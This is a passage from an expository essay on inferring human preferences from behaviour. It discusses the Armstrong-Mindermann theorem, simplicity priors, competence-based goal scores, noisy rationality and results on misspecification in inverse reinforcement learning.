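| $f_3$ | a pair $(p, R)$ | the policy $p(R)$ |
| $f_4$ | a pair $(p, R)$ | the pair $(-p, -R)$ |
| $f_5$ | a policy $\pi$ | the indifferent planner $p_\pi$ |
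| $f_6$ | a policy $\pi$ | the reward function $R_\pi$ |

Each operation should be a short program in any ordinary language. The greedy planner, for example, needs little more than a loop that compares each action with the best one so far. Chaining the operations turns any pair that fits the policy into a degenerate one. Applying $f_3$, then $f_5$, then $f_1$ gives the indifferent pair. Applying $f_3$, then $f_6$, then $f_2$ gives the greedy pair, and then applying $f_4$ gives the anti-greedy pair.

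Armstrong and Mindermann call a language $c$-reasonable if none of these three chains, nor $f_4$ alone, ever adds more than $c$ bits to the complexity of a pair. Writing $F_1$, $F_2$ and $F_3$ for the chains and $F_4$ for $f_4$, the condition is

$$\max_{(p,R),\,F_i}\; \big[K_L(F_i(p,R)) - K_L(p,R)\big] \;\leq\; c$$

By Proposition 7, each degenerate pair in a $c$-reasonable language is at most $c$ bits more complex than the simplest pair that fits the policy. This holds because applying the three chains to that simplest pair produces the three degenerate pairs, and each chain adds at most $c$ bits by definition.

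The proof works because every explanation of behaviour contains a procedure for computing that behaviour. Suppose a psychologist writes a perfect account of Alice, including her taste for vegetarian food and her tendency to give in to temptation at shop doors. Anyone can add a short instruction to run that account, keep the resulting policy and discard the psychology.

But this also means that the proposition proves less than it may seem to. Proposition 7 would still be true if the psychologist's account were the shortest possible description of Alice's behaviour and the degenerate pairs were slightly longer.

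### A goal and its opposite

If a pair $(p, R)$ fits the policy, so does $(-p, -R)$, because the two negations cancel. Proposition 8 shows that in a $c$-reasonable language, the complexities of these pairs differ by at most $c$ bits, since $f_4$ turns either one into the other. So for any account in which Alice wants to go to the cafe and plans fairly well, there is a similarly simple account in which she wants to avoid everything she seems to like and is bad at avoiding it.

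Similarly simple explanations can still differ greatly in prior probability. If $c$ is 20, $R$ could be $2^{20}$ (about a million) times as probable as $-R$ under the prior, or the reverse.

In fact, a far smaller advantage would be enough. Suppose a machine considers only these two reward functions and gives $R$ a probability of $q$. The expected value of following a policy $\pi'$ is then

$$q\,V_R^{\pi'} - (1-q)\,V_R^{\pi'} = (2q-1)\,V_R^{\pi'}$$

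For any $q$ above one half, the best policy is the best policy for $R$. If the two programs differ in length by one bit, $q$ is either 2/3 or 1/3, so that bit would decide whether the machine helps Alice or works against her. A language with a built-in command for finding a maximum but none for finding a minimum would probably give the right sign. Proposition 8 does not rule this out, but it would be a strange basis for protecting Alice's welfare.

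Physicists also often have theories that make the same predictions. They could call the electron's charge positive and the proton's negative, rewrite every equation to match, and predict the same experimental results. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives another example, in which invisible angels push all the particles in the universe around exactly as general relativity predicts. Occam's razor favours general relativity without angels, and no data will ever change the relative odds of the two theories. But this hardly matters in practice, because both predict orbits equally well.

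With preferences the choice of theory does matter, as in the button example. One commenter on the angel example describes a person who drinks coffee every morning. Perhaps they would rather not but can't wake up without it, in which case a helpful machine would help them drink less. The commenter then applies the same reasoning to someone who has never tried heroin. After trying it they would behave as if they wanted it, so a machine might infer that abstaining was the mistake.

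The comparison with physics also suggests an objection. We can explain the history of the universe with a pair too, made up of initial conditions and laws. This pair has degenerate versions, such as an empty starting state with a "law" that lists every later event. By the reasoning of Proposition 7, these versions are nearly as simple as the best physics. The objection is that if physicists can still trust Occam's razor, so can people inferring preferences.

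Part of the answer is that a physicist who only wants predictions does not need the split. The split matters for working out what would have happened if things had started differently, and physicists can often investigate that with another experiment. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what Alice would do in every possible state, so it has no experiments left to run. The objection still has some force, because it shows that simple degenerate rivals are not enough to discredit an explanation. The sensible pair must also be more complex than those rivals.

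### Is the sensible pair really longer?

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture (Conjecture 9) that a pair that agrees with human judgements about rationality is not close to the minimum complexity among the pairs that fit the policy. Their arguments are mostly qualitative because, they say, a formal definition of a sensible pair would probably already solve the problem.

To see what is at stake, suppose, purely as an illustration, that the sensible pair needs 200 bits beyond the policy and a degenerate pair needs at most 20. The prior then favours the degenerate pair by at least

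$$\frac{2^{-20}}{2^{-200}} = 2^{180} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{54}$$

Whether there is such a gap depends on how hard it is to get the sensible pair from the policy. A standard theorem about Kolmogorov complexity makes this exact. Since a pair determines its policy,

$$K_L(p,R) \approx K_L(\pi) + K_L(p,R \mid \pi^*)$$

up to a constant that depends only on the language. Here $\pi^*$ is the shortest program for the policy, and the last term is the length of the shortest program that produces the pair when given $\pi^*$. For a degenerate pair, this term is tiny. Conjecture 9 amounts to the claim that it is large for a sensible pair.

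If Alice's brain kept her wants separate from her planning, and the shortest program for her behaviour were divided the same way, a short instruction to split the program between those two parts might be enough to identify her wants. To know whether people are like this, we would have to look at what goes on inside them.

Armstrong and Mindermann's first argument for the conjecture is that human irrationality is complicated. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A sensible pair has to specify how strong this effect is for a particular person, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

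This shows that the sensible pair is complex, but the policy is complex too. A full record of what someone would pay in every situation already includes the exact effect of every irrelevant number. It does not include the judgement that paying more because of a social security number is a mistake, while paying more for better chocolate is not.

Their evidence that people disagree is more relevant, because it concerns those judgements. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied the Allais paradox, in which many people choose between gambles in a way that violates a standard axiom of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one of the answers. The order of questions can also affect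 how people assess their own values. So a description of the sensible pair has to specify whose judgement it follows, and perhaps when that judgement was made.

However, disagreement among judges may not add many bits by itself, since picking one judge from a list of a million takes only 20 bits. Describing what the judges have in common would take more, although this shared ability feels simple to us because we use it without effort. Armstrong and Mindermann compare it to social skills, which are easy for most people but very hard to write down as an algorithm.

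Asking Alice which of her choices were mistakes would not solve the problem. Her policy includes her answer to that question, so a program could put the question to $\pi^*$ and record the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann reject this approach because her answer would depend on how someone asked and what had happened to her beforehand. The question would also make the program too long. At 8 bits a character, an 80-character question takes 640 bits, before any instructions for turning the answer into a reward function. This is a rough upper figure, since a good compressor would shorten the question, but it is far above the 20 bits in the illustration.

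Armstrong and Mindermann's last argument is that people have looked for a simple method for thousands of years without finding one. Economists tried revealed preference. Philosophers have suggested reflective equilibrium, in which we adjust our principles and our judgements about cases until they agree, but nobody has defined this process precisely enough to settle disputes. Armstrong and Mindermann call this record indicative rather than a proof. It seems to me their weakest argument, because nobody has ever had a complete human policy to try a method on.

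In 2021 Armstrong restated the case more simply in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*. A person's biases and preferences together contain more information than their behaviour, or even their full policy, so the rest has to come from normative assumptions. One reader objected that behaviour contains a great deal of information, much of it irrelevant to what people want. That is true, but the argument depends on how much remains to be specified once the behaviour is known.

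*Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (Armstrong, 2021) illustrates the point with someone bidding for chocolate in a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid and everyone does best by bidding what the chocolate is worth to them. The seller describes milk chocolate as sweet and dark chocolate as sour, and the bidder prefers one of the two. To add some invented numbers, suppose the person bids \$4 for milk and \$2 for dark. They may value milk at \$4 and dark at \$2. Or they may value dark at \$4 and milk at \$2, but the word "sweet" adds \$2 to their bid and "sour" takes \$2 off. If these are the only possibilities, the bids don't show which is true, so the preference and the bias together contain one more bit of information than the bids.

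The missing information might be short. The 200 bits in the illustration above equal 25 characters of text. A simplicity prior has no realistic chance of finding them, but someone who knew what they were could easily type them. Armstrong suggested that a machine that already understood human concepts might need only a brief instruction, such as to treat a certain collection of psychology research as roughly true. When a reader asked whether this would yield the right assumptions, the reply was that it would not, but that it would probably come much closer than other approaches.

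One of the NeurIPS referees questioned the size of the constants in Armstrong and Mindermann's paper. The submitted version assumed that adding a certain function of the sensible pair to a description of the policy would lengthen that description by more than $5C$ bits, where $C$ was a constant covering the bits needed for the basic operations. The referee thought the 5 looked contrived to make the proof work, and noted that nothing in the paper kept $C$ small. If $C$ is large, saying that the degenerate pairs are among the simplest means little, because the number of pairs that qualify grows exponentially with $C$. The referee raised the paper's score after Armstrong and Mindermann explained why the function should be complex even given the policy.

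The published version moves the constant into the definition of a reasonable language and calls the claim about sensible pairs a conjecture. This is clearer, but it still gives no value for $c$. To illustrate its size roughly, the Python expression `lambda R: pi`, which defines an indifferent planner for a policy called `pi`, has 12 characters, or just under 100 bits. A constant of that size would not matter if a sensible pair needed thousands of bits beyond the policy, but it would if the pair needed only 50.

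### Other measures of simplicity

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run, and the greedy pair looks slow. To find the action with the highest reward, its planner checks every action, and each check runs the policy to see what Alice would do. With 100 actions, this takes about 100 times as long as running the policy once. A measure that penalised slow programs might exclude the greedy pair.

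Armstrong and Mindermann consider two such measures in an appendix. One adds the logarithm of the running time to the combined length of the programs for the planner and the reward function, and the other adds the running time itself. Neither helps against the indifferent pair, whose planner does not use the reward function and so runs as fast as the policy. Under the logarithmic measure, the greedy pair's delay also adds little, since running 100 times as long adds fewer than 7 bits.

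Adding the running time itself is a harsher penalty, but the degenerate pairs can avoid most of it if the planner receives the source code of the reward function. The planner can then check whether the code has the form "run this policy and give 1 if the action matches". If so, it runs the policy once and takes the resulting action. Otherwise it searches as before. The planner's output is unchanged, and the delay almost disappears. This does not show that a sensible pair would still be much more complex under a measure that counts time, so Conjecture 9 would need a new argument for such a measure.

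Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function does not work either. The indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function, and the greedy and anti-greedy pairs have very simple planners.

Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, as others have suggested, does not solve the problem. The rule excludes all three degenerate pairs, which put nearly everything into one part, but it allows combinations of them. Suppose that on weekdays Alice's planner is indifferent and her rewards are zero, and that at weekends her planner is greedy and she gets a reward of 1 for whatever she does. Her behaviour is now divided between the planner and the reward function, but we learn no more about what she wants than we did from the degenerate pairs. Dividing up the states differently can give whatever balance the rule requires. Armstrong and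 Mindermann add that most of the suggestions they had heard along these lines came from a desire to avoid the theorem, with no principled account of why planners and rewards should be equally complex.

### Scoring goals by competence

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, has a more principled proposal in *The learning-theoretic agenda* (2023). It asks how hard it would be to do as well as the person does at a given goal. For a utility function $U$ and a policy $\pi$, the score is

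$$\min_{\pi' :\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[U] \,\geq\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]} K(\pi') \;-\; K(U)$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]$ is the utility that the policy can expect to achieve. The minimum is the length of the shortest program that does at least as well as the person by the standard of $U$, and the second term subtracts the length of $U$ itself. Goals with the highest scores are the candidates for what the person is pursuing.

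This score is low for the degenerate pairs. If the goal is to do exactly what Alice does, a program has to copy her to match her, but describing the goal takes about as many bits as describing her policy, so the score is about zero. If the goal assigns zero to everything, even the shortest program matches her, so the score is again about zero. Reversed goals also score low, because someone who is good at getting what they want is bad at getting the opposite, and a trivial program can usually do as well.

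But with unlimited computing time, many genuine goals score badly too. The rules of chess are short, and so is a program that plays perfectly by searching every possible game, though no computer could finish the search. A grandmaster's skill at winning therefore scores badly by this measure. When a reader raised the general problem, Kosoy agreed that the version without limits on computation is only a toy model. A realistic version would have to count computing time as well as program length.

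Kosoy also conjectured that if a policy is ideal for two different utility functions, the two functions must agree locally, up to scale and an added constant. The conjecture is false as stated, because we can change the utility of whatever follows an action the agent never takes, and the same policy is still ideal as long as that action remains unattractive. Kosoy thinks other versions may be true. According to the page, imperfect agents pose a further difficulty, because errors in the inferred goal might cancel out any benefit from pursuing it more competently.

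*PreDCA*, a summary of an alignment protocol by Kosoy, gives a related formula. It divides a simplicity weight for the goal, $2^{-K(U)}$, by the probability that a random policy would do at least as well at that goal as the agent does. The choice of random policies is crucial. Suppose we pick every action by flipping a fair coin, and that it takes a billion bits to describe someone's brain. After two billion choices, the chance of matching that brain exactly is $2^{-2{,}000{,}000{,}000}$. Dividing by this probability raises the score of the goal "act exactly like this brain" by more than the billion-bit description lowers it, so the degenerate goal wins again. Drawing the random policies from a simplicity prior prevents this, because a shorter description of the brain then raises the chance of a match by about as much as it raises the goal's simplicity weight.

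Another commenter on *PreDCA* describes a problem that this repair does not fix. An ordinary person's behaviour probably serves happiness as measured by certain brain chemicals about as well as it serves happiness as people would understand it if they were much wiser. The chemical version is simpler to specify, so it gets the higher probability.

Testing for competence also differs from testing for accurate prediction. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes measuring how well we can predict a variable in a causal model by assuming that it optimises a given utility function. We can predict Alice perfectly by assuming that she optimises $R_\pi$, so a test of this kind cannot exclude the greedy pair unless we limit the goals we consider in some other way.

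Kosoy's score does exclude it, but by assuming that people's goals are the ones they pursue competently. This is a normative assumption, and it is questionable for a smoker who wants to quit but keeps failing, because it implies that the smoker's goal is to smoke.

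## Adding a model of human error to the behaviour

The most direct response to the theorem is to assume something about the planner. The usual assumption is noisy rationality, and an example shows how much the inferred preferences depend on it. Suppose a person picks tea over coffee 73 per cent of the time. Under noisy rationality, we can infer only that $\beta$ multiplied by the difference in value between the drinks is about 1. Each row below gives the same 73 per cent.

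| $\beta$ | Value of tea minus value of coffee | What the person is like |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Likes tea better and chooses fairly reliably |
| 2 | 0.5 | Likes tea slightly better and chooses more reliably |
| −1 | −1 | Likes coffee better and tends to choose the worse drink |

With more data, an observer could estimate the 73 per cent more precisely, but all three rows would still fit. The product is identifiable, meaning that unlimited data would determine it, but the two numbers multiplied to get it are not. An observer who assumes that $\beta$ is positive can discard the last row, and one who assumes that $\beta$ is 1 keeps only the first.

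Setting $\beta$ to 1 rather than 2 only changes the units, as long as the same $\beta$ applies to everything the person does. Suppose the same person, asked repeatedly, also picks a house with a garden over one without 73 per cent of the time. If $\beta$ is constant, the garden must matter to them as much as the tea. But perhaps they know their taste in drinks and find houses hard to judge, so that $\beta$ is 2 for drinks and 0.02 for houses. The garden is then worth 50 and the tea 0.5.

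### What a known planner leaves open

Now suppose that the observer has the planner exactly right, including $\beta$. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied this case. Their agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random, which makes it noisily rational. For such an agent, the standard equations of planning can be rearranged to give the reward:

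$$R(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[v(s')]$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight of the bonus and corresponds to $1/\beta$, $s'$ is the next state, and $v(s)$ is the long-run value of state $s$. The observer gets the first term from the person's behaviour. But any choice of $v$ gives a reward function that fits the behaviour, so the observer is still missing one number per state.

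Changing $v$ in this way is called potential shaping. It does no harm while the world stays the same. Suppose Alice takes a bus to the station, which is worth 0 to her, and goes into a cafe there, which is worth 1. If we add 0.5 to the reward for taking the bus and subtract 0.5 from the reward for everything she could do at the station, her choices stay the same, ignoring discounting. A machine using the altered rewards would still plan good trips for her.

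Then the bus company changes the route, and the bus brings Alice back to her front door. Riding it is now useless to her, but the machine still counts 0.5 for each ride and would keep her on the bus all evening. Alice would have stopped taking the bus after the change, so an observer who watched her before and after it could have avoided this mistake. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant.

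Recent theory has extended these results, but only for an observer who already knows the planner. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers continuous states and actions, and proves that behaviour in one environment determines the reward only up to potential shaping and changes to the reward in situations that never arise. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule to pick one of the reward functions that fit the behaviour, and gives guarantees for estimating it from limited data. The rule gives the estimate a definite target, but it is a convention, and the person's own reward function may be a different one that fits equally well.

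### Assuming a particular bias

Evans and colleagues let the observer choose between a few kinds of planner. They describe a person by their utilities, their beliefs about the world, how random their choices are, and how strongly they discount the future. Another variable records whether the person discounts hyperbolically and, if so, whether they foresee their own weakness, as Beth does and Alice doesn't. Their program starts by treating a limited range of values for each quantity as equally likely, then works out how well each combination explains the observed walk.

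A bias of a known form can make behaviour more informative. With the distances and discounting in the earlier calculation, Alice would set out for the cafe only if it was worth more than 1.5 times as much to her as the doughnut, and give in at the shop door only if it was worth less than 3 times as much. So if she does both on one walk, we can infer that she values the cafe between 1.5 and 3 times as much as the doughnut. If we assumed she was perfectly rational, the same walk would show only that she likes the doughnut at least as much as the cafe.

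In an example from Chan and colleagues, a person stands near a hole, with two rewards of different sizes on offer. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer can't tell which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one, which reveals their preference.

Evans and colleagues also tested their program on three walks by the same person, two ending at the doughnut shop and one at the cafe. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the cafe. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the cafe visit as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 54 per cent thought the person preferred the cafe, with a margin of error of 7 points.

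False beliefs can also explain behaviour. If a noodle shop on Beth's long route is closed, she may have taken that route to avoid doughnuts, or because she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed. When Evans and colleagues asked people to explain such walks in their own words, the three most common kinds of explanation were also the three that the program rated most plausible. Both the people and the program ranked false beliefs and simple preferences above temptation.

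These tests measure agreement with human judges. The walkers were figures on a map, so there were no real preferences to check the answers against, and Evans and colleagues list finding another standard as a priority for future work. If Armstrong and Mindermann are right that people share normative assumptions, a program whose answers match those of human judges probably has some of those assumptions built in. That may be what we want, but someone still had to choose hyperbolic discounting and false beliefs from the hundreds of biases psychologists have described.

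### Learning the bias together with the reward

A machine that assumes the wrong human bias can infer the wrong preferences and act harmfully on them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A machine that instead attributes the delay to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys late nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

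Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data, representing it with a neural network whose layers mimic a standard planning algorithm. The network takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. Training can adjust the network, the rewards or both until the policy matches the observed behaviour.

They tested this on simulated demonstrators moving around random 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarding or punishing squares. One demonstrator planned perfectly. The others discounted future rewards hyperbolically, with or without anticipating that their preferences would change, looked only a few steps ahead, or overestimated or underestimated the chance that their moves would succeed. Each also had a noisy version, making twelve demonstrators in all.

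The researchers needed assumptions because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. They always assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way across similar environments. In one version they also assumed the demonstrator was close to optimal, so they first trained the network to imitate perfect planners and then adjusted it to fit the demonstrator. In another they supplied the true rewards for 7,000 of 8,000 tasks, learned the planner from those, and inferred the rewards for the other 1,000.

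The table gives the main results. The reward columns show the percentage of the maximum true reward that a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards. The last column shows the percentage of the demonstrator's moves that each method predicted correctly after the walls had moved.

| Assumption about the planner | Reward, all 12 demonstrators | Reward, perfect demonstrator | Moves predicted, perfect demonstrator |
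|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planning | 67.0 | 87.3 | 61.3 |
| Noisy rationality | 79.7 | 73.9 | 59.8 |
| Same in all tasks, some rewards known | 89.5 | 86.9 | 62.0 |
| Same in all tasks, close to optimal | 86.4 | 88.5 | 63.6 |
| Same in all tasks | 2.6 | 2.6 | 72.4 |
| Exact planning algorithm, no learning | 71.9 | 98.1 | 25.7 |

With only the assumption of a shared planner, the network predicted more moves correctly than any other method but recovered almost none of the reward. As we would expect from the theorem, it found a planner and rewards that together fit the behaviour, but the rewards meant nothing by themselves. The exact algorithm predicted the fewest moves correctly and recovered nearly all the reward. So a method's predictive accuracy did not show whether it had found what the demonstrator wanted.

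The result is also relevant to Occam's razor. On Daniel Filan's podcast about AI safety research, Shah said that assuming a shared planner had just meant using one neural network in the code. He described this as a kind of simplicity prior, because neural networks tend to favour simple functions. This prior didn't help until the researchers added an assumption about competence or supplied some true rewards.

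Shah and colleagues called their findings mixed. Learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one, but they thought this gain was much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact algorithm with a neural network. That is true for the demonstrators without noise. The exact algorithm did better than either learning method on all of them, even though it ignored their biases. But it scored only 8.7 per cent on the noisy version of the perfect planner, and it did worse than learning on average across all twelve demonstrators.

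The test may also have been too easy for methods that ignore bias. Shah told Filan that success mostly depended on finding the square with the highest reward. An observer can often do this by seeing where a demonstrator ends up, without understanding the detours.

Shah was surprised that knowing most of the true rewards helped so little. It is also hard to know any of them outside a simulation. Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets, since two tickets double the chance of winning and so should be worth twice as much as one. This works only for people who weigh probabilities correctly, which is itself an assumption about the planner.

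By the time of the interview, Shah no longer expected the paper to matter for aligning very capable AI. He still thought such systems would need to infer what people want, but from many sources, of which observed behaviour would be a small part.

### Many kinds of evidence

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) show in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* how a robot could combine such sources. They treat everything a person does as a noisily rational choice. The robot has to know which options the person had and what each would mean for its own behaviour. For example, someone who presses the robot's off switch could have let it carry on, so the robot can infer that the person would rather have it stand still than finish what it was doing.

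The same reasoning applies to less obvious evidence. A robot could obey the instruction "Do not go into the water" by never moving, but someone who wanted that would have said so. A clean carpet next to a paved path suggests that people have been avoiding the carpet. The kind of feedback a person gives can also be informative, since someone who switches the robot off has chosen not to correct it. In the simulations, demonstrations were the most useful evidence at first, and comparisons between two behaviours became more useful later.

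Jeon and colleagues combine the evidence by multiplying the probabilities of all the observed choices, each with its own $\beta$. But these probabilities stay the same if we reverse the sign of the reward and of every $\beta$. So the robot must still assume that people tend to choose what they want, however many kinds of evidence it has.

The relative sizes of the $\beta$s also matter when the evidence conflicts. Suppose Alice either values the cafe at 1 and a doughnut at 0.6, or the other way round. She walks into the doughnut shop, lets a robot deliver doughnuts without stopping it, and has an empty doughnut box in her kitchen. But she says she would rather eat at the cafe. If we treat each of these four observations as a choice between the two foods with $\beta = 5$, each favours one hypothesis by about 7 to 1, and together they favour doughnuts by about 55 to 1. If we raise $\beta$ to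 20 only for her statement, the combined evidence favours the cafe by about 7 to 1.

The calculation also assumes that the four pieces of evidence are independent once we know what she wants, which is false if the first three all come from the same weakness. In *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, Shah suggested adding rules for cases where people's words and actions disagree, but knew of no work that tried to resolve such conflicts. Jeon and colleagues warned that if the robot's model of people is wrong, learning from them may produce a worse reward function than a designer could write by hand.

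### Which errors in the planner are harmless

Any model of human choice simple enough to use will be wrong in some respect, a problem researchers call misspecification. Steinhardt and Evans describe several ways this can mislead an observer. The observer may conclude that someone who walks to a cafe that has already closed wanted a walk, or that someone who keeps forgetting a password enjoys resetting it. If a pilot who is attacked hits back by reflex, an observer who counts this as a choice is already making an assumption about which movements express what people value.

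They also simulated someone who has nine days to do a tedious task and does it on the last possible day. After six days, an observer who assumed rational planning with random errors was very confident that the person didn't care about the task. When the person finally did it, the observer attributed the whole sequence to noise and returned to roughly its original estimate. An observer who allowed for hyperbolic discounting never became confident that the person didn't care.

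Good predictions can hide such mistakes. Suppose someone does 99 days of boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. An observer who thinks the person enjoys boring work will predict their behaviour correctly 99 per cent of the time. An observer who understands the goal but makes a few small errors about how people pursue it could easily predict less accurately.

A flexible reward function can also hide a person's mistakes. In the interview with Filan, Shah said that a machine that sees someone eat cake shouldn't conclude that the person doesn't care how long they live. Filan objected that the machine would also see them put on a seatbelt. Shah answered that if we assume the person plans perfectly, we would conclude that they mind dying in a crash but don't mind dying from the effects of eating cake. We can keep adding details like this to the reward function and never have to admit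 that the person makes mistakes.

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate have worked out which errors in the assumed planner are harmless. They count an error as harmless if the observer still infers a reward function with the same best policies as the person's own. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that no error is harmless if the observer assumes perfect planning, but many are if the observer assumes noisy rationality.

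*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes those errors exactly. Assuming noisy rationality does no harm if the real planner takes every action at least occasionally and its most likely actions in each state are the best ones. Assuming the wrong positive $\beta$ does no harm even by a stricter standard, that the inferred reward function must rank all policies correctly. So mistaking a $\beta$ of 1 for 2 in the tea example is harmless, provided $\beta$ is constant.

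This explains why noisy rationality often works and why it fails for Alice. Its formula for random error doesn't need to be accurate, but people must choose what they prefer more often than not. If Alice gave in at the shop door on 45 evenings out of 100, an observer could treat her lapses as noise and correctly infer that she prefers the cafe. If she gave in on 55, the observer would get her preference backwards.

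Inferring preferences with any of the standard planners can fail if the observer assumes the wrong discount factor or the wrong model of how actions lead to outcomes. Suppose a person's discount factor is 0.9 a day. They would take a reward of 1 today over any reward below 194 in fifty days. If they turn down the later reward, an observer who assumes a factor of 0.95 will infer that it is worth less than 13. Both factors sound reasonable, and few people could say which is closer to their own.

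### Do mild assumptions suffice?

Many researchers accept some misspecification in the hope that a small error in the planner will cause only a small error in the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that this hope is often misplaced, because very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, although they begin with a similar negative result.

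They prove that for any assumed planner and any set of observed actions from a continuous range, a true planner can be as close as we like to the assumed one in every state, yet lead the observer to infer rewards with a squared error more than half the largest possible. To construct this planner, they change the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the observer happened to see. They consider this too contrived to expect in practice.

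Their positive result rules out such constructions. It requires both planners to respond smoothly to changes in the reward: roughly, if raising a reward makes an action less likely, raising it further must not make the action more likely again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because the chocolate has improved. Under this condition,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\leq\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_s\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big]$$

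where $\theta^*$ stands for the true rewards and $\tilde\theta$ for the inferred ones, $\pi^*$ is the person's way of acting on given rewards, $\tilde\pi$ is the assumed one, and $c$ measures how strongly the smoothness condition holds. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ. The bound means that a better model of the person guarantees better rewards.

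In their experiments, errors in the inferred reward did shrink as the model improved. Some experiments used simulated biases. Another used data they collected from ten people playing a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players, then moved the assumed planner step by step from near-perfect play towards that imitation. The inferred position of the pad became more accurate as they did so.

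This is good evidence for tasks like landing a spacecraft. The unknown reward was a single number, the position of the pad. The researchers had set it themselves, so they could describe how people play when aiming for a given pad. Nobody has a comparable record of how Alice behaves when she is known to want to go to the cafe.

The bound can also be too loose to help. Hong and colleagues give a formula that limits how much a wrong discount factor can contribute to the divergence. With four actions, rewards between −1 and 1, a true discount factor of 0.9 and an assumed one of 0.95, the limit is 80, which rules nothing out because the divergence between two such planners can't exceed about 41 anyway.

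A more serious difficulty is that the observer can't measure the divergence from behaviour, because the divergence compares what the person does with what the assumed planner would do given the true rewards, which the observer is trying to find. In the button example, an observer who assumes rationality can predict an anti-rational person's presses perfectly by getting the rewards backwards, even though the true divergence is huge. Hong and colleagues acknowledge a related danger, that someone might rely on the bound when its conditions fail and unknowingly infer catastrophically bad rewards. They also assume that the data would identify the true rewards if the planner were known.

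Considering several planners doesn't solve this. As Shah points out in *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, a machine that is uncertain about what people want will eventually run out of new evidence. It will then maximise the average of the remaining reward functions, weighted by their probabilities. As in the button example, those probabilities still depend on what the designer assumed at the start.

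Mild assumptions seem to be enough when the task is narrow and people mostly do it well. They are much riskier for ambitious value learning, where the machine has to correct mistakes that people make more often than not. A machine that assumed people were nearly optimal would treat many of those mistakes as preferences.

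## Preferences as parts of a person's mental models

Theorem 1 applies to an observer who sees only behaviour. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider an observer who can also look inside the person's head. Alice is now playing poker against Bob. She has a full house of kings and tens, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is one of his 990 possible hands, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice can fold or call, and if she calls, the player with the better hand wins the money.

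She calls. She may want the money and trust the odds. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win big, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. In this hand the second goal is the exact negative of the first, yet her call fits both equally well.

Suppose we can read the program that Alice runs. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above one half. Another estimates her chance from Bob's manner and calls if the chance is below one half. Both programs call here, but anyone reading the code would say that Alice wants money if she runs the first and Bob's affection if she runs the second.

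Readers pointed out that we could tell these two Alices apart without the code, for example by watching what Alice does after glimpsing Bob's cards. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong replied that such observations tell the two apart only because we already assume a lot about how people behave. Theorem 1 implies that an agent that wants Bob could act like the money-lover in every situation.

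### How looking inside escapes the theorem

Two programs can produce the same policy but work differently internally. A rule that infers preferences from programs can therefore assign different preferences to each, which no rule that uses only the policy can do.

Somebody still has to choose the rule that assigns a reward function to a brain. We could even repeat the proof of Theorem 1 for these rules, to show that for any brain and any reward function, some rule assigns that function to that brain. Armstrong accepts this. He defines certain features of people's mental models as their preferences, calls the definition a normative assumption, and says that nothing in the universe compels us to adopt it. But people can judge it more easily than a theory of the planner. "What you judge to be better, in your own thinking, counts as something you prefer" is short and close to how people already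 talk, and it does not require a list of every human bias.

In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) also argued that choices alone are a poor guide to preferences. In one experiment he cites, children point to one of two trays, one with five treats and one with two, knowing that they will receive the treats on the other tray. Three-year-olds often point to the tray with five treats anyway, and get two. An observer who saw only their choices would conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

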